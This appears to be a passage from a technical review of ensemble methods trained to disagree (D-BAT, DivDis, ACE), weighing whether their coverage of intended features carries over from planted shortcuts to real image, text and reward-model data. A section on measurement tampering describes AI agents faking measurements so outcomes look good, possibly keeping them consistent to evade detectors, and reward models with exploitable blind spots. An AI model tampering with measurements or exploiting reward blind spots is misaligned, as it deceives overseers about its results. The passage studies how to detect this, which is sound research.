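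The reruns used a different version of the Waterbirds images and left out the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training. Either change could explain part of the gap between the reruns' 70.5% and DivDis's original 82.4%.

Benoit and colleagues also looked at what the members learn when they miss the intended feature. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and constructed a second, artificial labelling that matched this split on every training image. D-BAT and DivDis reached only 60.1% and 57.3% on the intended split.

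The researchers tested whether the members' answers were just noise by training pairs of new networks on those answers, with different random seeds, and measuring how often each pair agreed on new images. The pairs agreed about 82% of the time when trained on D-BAT's answers, 81% on DivDis's, 83% on the intended labels, and 63% on random labels. The members had therefore learned regular patterns that suit the network, but not the intended pattern.

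### One target set, two networks

The right target set can also depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with two artificial labellings of CIFAR-10. One was easy for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network whose design doesn't account for image layout, and the other was easy for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. Both labellings matched the intended label on every training image. They then built two target sets. In each, one labelling was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

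| Target set | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| MLP's shortcut right half the time, ResNet's always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The first model learns whichever shortcut its architecture favours, so the same target set has a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for the other. D-BAT works best at 1, and at 0.5 both networks performed close to chance. A user who doesn't know which shortcut the first model learned can't know the relevant mix rate, even with a complete description of the target set.

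The two high scores are probably inflated. The test images came from the same distribution as the target images, so when the mix rate was 1, every test image was a conflict example. A network that distinguished these images from the training images and reversed its shortcut on them would also have scored highly.

This was a deliberate worst case. The contrast was weaker for another pair of networks. A vision transformer scored 76.4% with the target set that suited it and 68.1% with the one that suited the ResNet-18.

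### Whether more members help

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from adding members beyond two, so a larger ensemble did not make up for a poor choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC with the second-best network, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each got about 45% of the worst cell right, well below the second model.

The researchers' early explanation for DivDis's decline with many heads is that the method averages its penalty over all pairs of heads. With two heads, making one an exact copy of the other adds 0.69 nats to the penalty. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one pair of copies adds only about 0.0003 nats, and the penalty does little to separate them. Penalising the most similar pair instead of the average might work better.

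These results come from Waterbirds-CC, which has two planted features, and from a dataset of household objects with none. They don't show that extra ensemble members are useless on datasets with more features to cover, such as the collages.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each member a different architecture and pretraining. Their CIFAR-10 experiment gives some reason to expect this to help. For either target set, someone who ran D-BAT once with the MLP and once with the ResNet-18 would have had a model with at least 77% accuracy, without knowing which network suited that set. They would still have needed labels to identify that model.

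## Whether coverage carries over to unknown shortcuts

Someone who plants two features knows what to look for. Someone with ordinary data usually doesn't, which leads to an argument that planted tests overstate coverage:

1. Real data contain many features that predict the label, and nobody has a list of them.
2. A small ensemble tends to find only the easiest few.
3. In a planted pair, the intended feature is at worst the second easiest. In real data it may rank far lower.
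4. So an ensemble can cover a planted pair perfectly and still miss the intended feature on a real task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how far each premise holds.

### Features that nobody listed

Real training data contain predictive features that nobody planned. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces one in Tülu3, an open language model that tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics questions. Some of the mathematics examples in its fine-tuning data contained that phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase and retrained the model, it never used the phrase, so the behavior did not come from pretraining.

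Teney and colleagues conclude from their 2022 experiments on real images that an image dataset can also contain far more than two such features. In one example, three models gave the same answer when asked whether a man was wearing glasses, but each relied on different parts of the picture. People may not be able to understand some of the rules that models learn this way, and a list written by people would leave those out.

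The list of possible shortcuts may still be short enough to work with. Teney and colleagues trained groups of classifiers to differ from one another on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, using the outputs of a frozen network as inputs. The best classifier in a group stopped improving once the group had about 10 to 14 members, close to their estimate of 12 independent directions in which the data vary. The images themselves probably vary in more directions because, as Pagliardini and colleagues point out, a network can discard features during its original training, and classifiers trained on its outputs can't recover them.

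Software can also draw up part of the list. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program for finding shortcuts in text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning.
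4. If the classifier then becomes less likely to give the associated label, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier really uses.

On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the program confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. On a sentiment task it found no shortcuts that the classifier used, so not every real dataset causes this problem. The program can find only patterns that a short piece of code can check for, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never", but not whether it makes a false claim.

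A complete list of features may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they agree on every target input, so an ensemble only needs to cover differences that change the output on those inputs. For example, one classifier might identify camels by the hump and another by the face. If they agree on every photograph the user will ever take, an ensemble that contains either one covers both. Forty features might then reduce to five or six groups.

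This reply works only if the target set includes the inputs that separate the groups. Suppose two rules differ on one input in 10,000. A random target set of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of including one such input, so the rules will usually look identical on that set. The reply is therefore much more convincing for a photo-sorting app than for a system where one rare mistake could be catastrophic.

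### How far down the list an ensemble reaches

Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT in terms close to the second premise. They aim for diverse but still simple hypotheses, and write that the best one may be "somewhere within the top-k simplest hypotheses". D-BAT searches a little further down the list than ordinary training does, but their description gives no reason to expect it to reach a feature near the bottom.

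Adding members to an ensemble may not uncover many more alternative hypotheses. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compared interpretations of psychotherapy cases written by 16 language models from ten families. On average, the 16 models produced as much variety as 1.69 fully distinct interpretations, while repeated runs of a single model produced 1.43. The study measured variety in written answers rather than in learned features, but it shows that an ensemble with many members can still produce few distinct alternatives.

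Other results are more encouraging. On the four-part collages, eight of Teney and colleagues' models came within two percentage points of the single-feature ceiling on every part after some fine-tuning. A small ensemble can therefore learn at least the four easiest features, although this one used unlabelled images in which the four parts varied independently. Using different pretrained models can also help. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on.

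Pretraining might also make the intended feature easier to learn relative to other features. Daniels and colleagues appeal to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, which says roughly that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, including those people use. If it holds, the easiest features for a pretrained network to learn should often be ones that people recognise. Supervised pretraining improved results on Waterbirds-CC, which fits this idea.

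But the model also has to favour the intended feature over other recognisable features. In the feature-strength experiments, a pretrained language model relied on emotional tone rather than on whether someone was lying, although people recognise both.

### From second place to fortieth

A thought experiment shows how much the rank of the intended feature matters. Suppose 40 features each predict the training labels perfectly, and we rank them from easiest to hardest. We train five members, and each learns exactly one feature. Here are three simple models of how the members might choose:

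- **Easiest first:** each member learns the easiest feature that no earlier member has learned. This is an idealised form of disagreement training.
- **Random without repeats:** the members learn different features, and ease makes no difference.
- **Independent runs:** each member learns a feature with probability proportional to one divided by its rank, whatever the others learn.

The table gives the chance that at least one of the five members learns the intended feature. The first column is for a planted pair, where only two features exist and the intended one is harder to learn.

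| How members choose | 2nd of 2 | 2nd of 40 | 40th of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random without repeats | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Independent runs | 87% | 46% | 3% |

An ensemble that takes the easiest features first always finds the intended feature if it is the second easiest, but never if it is the fortieth easiest, because that would require 40 members. Independent runs would need 512 members for a 95% chance of finding the fortieth.

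The argument doesn't depend on simplicity bias. In the random model, which has no preference for easy features, coverage still falls from 100% to 12.5% because five members can't cover 40 features. The planted pair gives a high score under all three models, so an experimenter would have to plant more features to find out which model describes real training. The collage results, where coverage fell as the parts got harder, suggest something between the easiest-first and random models.

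All three models treat each feature as a single item on the list, which may be too pessimistic. The "vehicle" feature in the planted images is a bundle of features. Wheels, outline and cargo bed can all help to separate cars from trucks, and a member that uses any reliable combination of them counts as using the vehicle feature. A real intended feature may be just as broad. If a tumour shows several visible signs, an ensemble needs to find only one reliable sign or combination of signs, and the easiest to find may rank well above fortieth.

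Lying is a harder case. A false sentence about tides and a false sentence about a king's reign need not share any surface property, so a model may have no easy way to tell false sentences from true ones. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, D-BAT and DivDis failed to recover a split of CIFAR-10 classes, possibly for the same reason.

Finding the intended feature may also require too much computation, even when the data contain enough information to identify it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs datasets, each drawn from several environments, in which an exhaustive search can identify the intended feature from a moderate number of examples. No efficient algorithm can do the same if a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes. This is a worst-case result about constructed data, so it doesn't show that photographs are this difficult.

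### Real labels often contain counterexamples

The thought experiment assumed that every feature predicts the labels perfectly. Most real shortcuts fail occasionally, and each failure is evidence in favour of the intended feature. Tests whose planted features correlate perfectly with the labels may therefore understate what is possible on real data.

Daniels and colleagues' ordinary networks got 51.1% of the worst cell right on the original Waterbirds data, which include some mismatched backgrounds. Lee and colleagues' networks got 7.0% right on Waterbirds-CC. Differences in training settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

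However, the counterexamples helped DivDis much less. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, its worst-cell accuracy was only about three percentage points higher on the original Waterbirds data than on Waterbirds-CC. On the original CelebA data, which also contain counterexamples, DivDis reached 55.0% in the worst cell when tuned on worst-cell accuracy, while *Just Train Twice*, a method designed to use counterexamples, reached 81.1%. With tuning on average accuracy, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and *Just Train Twice* fell to 40.6%. Incomplete correlation is therefore a good reason to be more optimistic about real tasks, but the improvement may come from methods other than disagreement.

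The reply also weakens as counterexamples get rarer. If a shortcut fails once in 1,000 examples, a dataset of 10,000 has only about ten counterexamples, which a large network can memorise. Counterexamples also don't necessarily remove an unwanted behaviour. In the Tülu3 experiments, changing the mixture of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model used it. The model had learned a probability of writing the phrase, and extra examples without it only shifted that probability.

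### Disagreement about the wrong thing

Even when training makes ensemble members disagree, they may do so by telling the two datasets apart or by using unrelated features, as the D-BAT and ACE papers acknowledge.

Suppose some target photographs include a fence, but no training photographs do. One ensemble member classifies by the background, and another does the same but gives the opposite answer whenever it detects a fence. Both fit the training labels perfectly, and they disagree on every photograph with a fence. But neither has learned to recognise the animal, and the ensemble has used one of its members on a rule that nobody would want.

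Planted tests probably make this failure look rarer than it is. Their training and target images usually come from the same collections and are processed the same way, so they differ in little besides how the features are paired. Real target data often come from another hospital, camera or year, which gives a network many easy ways to tell the datasets apart.

This failure doesn't always happen. In Camelyon17, where images look different from hospital to hospital, D-BAT did much better than ordinary training at a new hospital. A second model that reversed the ordinary network's answers there would have scored about 20%, so D-BAT's second model must have learned something more useful.

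Daniels and colleagues suggest a remedy from *domain adaptation*, the study of transferring a model from one kind of data to another. Training could penalise differences between the network's internal representations of the two datasets, making it harder for a member to detect which dataset an input came from. Pagliardini and colleagues see a basic limit to such matching. A model that labels both a crane and a porcupine "crane" treats the two inputs alike but is wrong about one of them.

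Irrelevant disagreement does less harm when the ensemble is only used to flag unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and made them disagree on images from the other five. They then tested the networks on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. An ordinary ensemble often gave one of its five classes a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensemble's highest probability was mostly below 0.7. None of the five classes was right for these images, so any disagreement was an improvement. But disagreement between two wrong members doesn't help a user who wants to pick out a correct one.

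### Results on shortcuts that nobody planted

If coverage carries over, ensembles trained to disagree should help on datasets whose shortcuts arose naturally. The table compares ordinary training with the better of two members trained to disagree.

| Test | Method | Ordinary training | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | D-BAT | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Office-Home, unlabelled test-style photographs | D-BAT | 50.4% | 51.1% |
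| Office-Home, unlabelled artworks | D-BAT | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Chest X-rays, patients without a drain | DivDis | AUC 0.717 | AUC 0.737 |

**Camelyon17** has by far the largest gain. Using labels to pick the better member explains little of it, because averaging D-BAT's two members gave 91.9%, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary pair. DivDis reached 90.4%. But the unlabelled images help even without disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, NoisyStudent, which trains a network on labels predicted by an earlier one, reached 86.7%, about halfway between ordinary training and D-BAT, although the settings may not match exactly.

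Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. The gain of 0.7 percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs, and it disappeared when the unlabelled images were artworks.

Of these datasets, only the chest X-rays have a known shortcut, the drain. On patients without a drain, training on the network's own predicted labels raised the AUC only to 0.721, so most of DivDis's gain probably came from the disagreement. On patients with a drain, DivDis scored 0.902 and ordinary training 0.904. A pure drain detector would score 0.5 or less on patients without a drain, because it couldn't tell them from healthy people. The ordinary network was therefore already using other signs of the disease, and DivDis only made it rely on them slightly more.

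None of these scores measures coverage, because the tests compare the members with a single label rather than with several hypotheses. A rise in accuracy doesn't show that a member learned the intended feature either. For example, suppose the ordinary network on Camelyon17 relies on stain colour, which happens to match the correct label in 80% of images at the new hospital, and the second model relies on the thickness of the tissue slice, which matches in 93%. These invented rules would produce almost exactly the published accuracies, but neither model would be detecting cancer, and both might fail at the next hospital.

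Teney and colleagues tested their Camelyon17 classifiers on images from two sources outside the training data, and the classifier that did best on one was typically not the best on the other. They warn that high accuracy on new data can be an accident and doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable. Accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) predicted accuracy on the whole test set almost perfectly, so a small number of labels was enough to choose a classifier for one source. But that classifier may not be the best for other sources, so a user who moves to another hospital would need to choose again.

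A small gain is just as hard to interpret, because accuracy alone can't show whether D-BAT failed to recover a missing hypothesis or there was none to recover. There would be none if the networks on Office-Home follow no dominant shortcut and photographs are simply harder for them to classify than clip art.

Testing coverage on natural data would require conflict examples for several candidate features. Ravuru and Srivastava's program could supply some of these examples for text, since it finds features that a classifier uses and rewrites examples to remove those features. An experimenter could then check which ensemble members change their answers when each feature is removed. This test would cover only the shortcuts the program finds, but those shortcuts would be naturally occurring.

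### Tampered measurements

ACE's test on measurement tampering is closer to a safety application. On trusted examples, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good" always give the same answer. They can differ on untrusted examples, where the AI agent may have tampered with the measurements. This is effectively a planted pair, but a real developer might have to worry about this shortcut.

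Daniels and colleagues ran each experiment with eight random seeds on two datasets, one with a small language model for code and the other with a general language model. They scored each method by how well it separated real successes from faked ones. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and both did better than the simple baselines. Neither beat the leading method, which had AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark paper. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in random initialisation and data order explain this gap, and they advise against comparing scores across the two papers.

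ACE and DivDis worked without any measurements on the untrusted examples. This could be an advantage against an agent capable of keeping all the measurements consistent, since the leading method works by detecting inconsistencies among them. The test doesn't include such an agent, so this possible advantage is untested.

The untrusted examples were also harder overall than the trusted ones. Daniels and colleagues point out that this makes ensemble members more likely to disagree on cases where the outcome and the measurements match. ACE's good results are therefore some evidence that it can work despite irrelevant differences between datasets, but weaker evidence about unknown shortcuts, because the experimenters already knew the shortcut.

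### Language models and reward models

In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested related methods on both a planted pair and language models. One method used the joined images of digits and vehicles and trained networks in successive rounds, each pushing the network to learn new features. Networks from late rounds contained much more information about the vehicle than those from early rounds. On ordinary image classification, this method did no better than an ensemble whose members differed only in random seed. Another method, which made the members differ in which pairs of images they represented as similar, did better than that ensemble.

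On language models, none of the thesis's methods beat an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their random seeds. Yunis tried making the members' internal representations differ, making their predictions differ, and giving extra weight to selected words. These methods made a negligible difference to how well the ensemble predicted text unlike its training data.

This is the most direct evidence here that success on a planted pair may not carry over. But prediction quality is an imperfect measure of coverage, since an ensemble could contain an unusual and useful member whose contribution is lost in averaging. The language models may also have had no strong shortcut to avoid.

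Reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, are a natural place to look for coverage. Developers train the language model to get high scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes several ways researchers use disagreement among reward models. Some lower the reward when the models disagree. Others ask people to label the comparisons on which the models disagree most. One method trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not.

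None of these methods can detect a mistake that every reward model makes, such as giving a high score to a long, false answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembles make reward models more robust but don't eliminate their exploitable blind spots. In the first stages of their program, Ravuru and Srivastava found spurious correlations that could serve as shortcuts in RewardBench2, a collection of preference comparisons, but they didn't test whether any reward model relied on them.

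Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, built an ensemble of 100 heads on a reward model with two billion parameters. Each head also has a small random network attached, which never changes during training and whose output is added to the head's own. This keeps the heads from all becoming the same function, without an unlabelled target set or a disagreement penalty. The user labels a few comparisons of the kind they care about, and head $k$ then gets the weight

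$$w_k = \frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},$$

where $c_k$ is the number of those comparisons it gets right. With ten labels, a head that gets nine right has about 20 times the weight of one that gets six right.

They tested the ensemble on RewardBench, a collection of 27 sets of comparisons. The table shows accuracy overall and on its difficult chat questions.

| Reward model | Overall | Difficult chat |
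|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 75.2% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5% | 72.9% |
| 100 heads, reweighted with 10 labels per set | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| Best head, chosen with the test labels | 90.0% | 81.8% |

Reweighting helped overall, so the heads must have differed in useful ways. It didn't help on the difficult chat questions, even though the best head scored about nine points higher than the equally weighted ensemble. Perhaps the ensemble contained a much better head that ten labels couldn't identify. But the best of 100 scores is likely to be partly due to luck. If 100 independent heads each had a true accuracy of 73%, the best score on a set of 100 comparisons would average about 84%. The real heads share nearly all their weights, so their errors are far from independent and luck should raise the best score by less. Without a second test set, we can't tell how much of the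 nine-point gap is real.

Reweighting improved accuracy on Camelyon17 but gave no further gain on four other datasets with natural shifts. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that some natural shifts leave little ambiguity for an ensemble to resolve.

Their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness comes closest to a coverage test for a reward model. It has two named hypotheses that often conflict, along with a separately fine-tuned model for each. The model fine-tuned for helpfulness got 73.0% of the helpfulness comparisons right but only 32.6% of the harmlessness comparisons. The model fine-tuned for harmlessness got 73.3% on harmlessness and 32.1% on helpfulness. If we take these models as the ceilings and 50% as chance, we can calculate normalised scores for the ensemble:

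| Ensemble | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Reweighted for each goal | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The published table appears to swap the labels of the two reweighted ensembles, so these scores use the higher result for each goal. The heads covered helpfulness fairly well and harmlessness poorly. A single head might have scored higher than the weighted mixture, so 0.33 isn't an upper limit on the ensemble's coverage of harmlessness. The training data were ordinary preference comparisons, and nobody had made the two goals agree in them. The experiment therefore tests how well an ensemble represents conflicting preferences, not whether it can separate two goals that agree in every training example.

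A planted version would be easy to build. An experimenter could train the heads only on comparisons in which the more accurate answer is also longer, then test each head on comparisons in which the more accurate answer is shorter. To address the argument about rank, the training comparisons would also need several other shortcuts, such as a confident tone, bulleted lists and praise for the user, and accuracy would need to be the hardest feature to learn.
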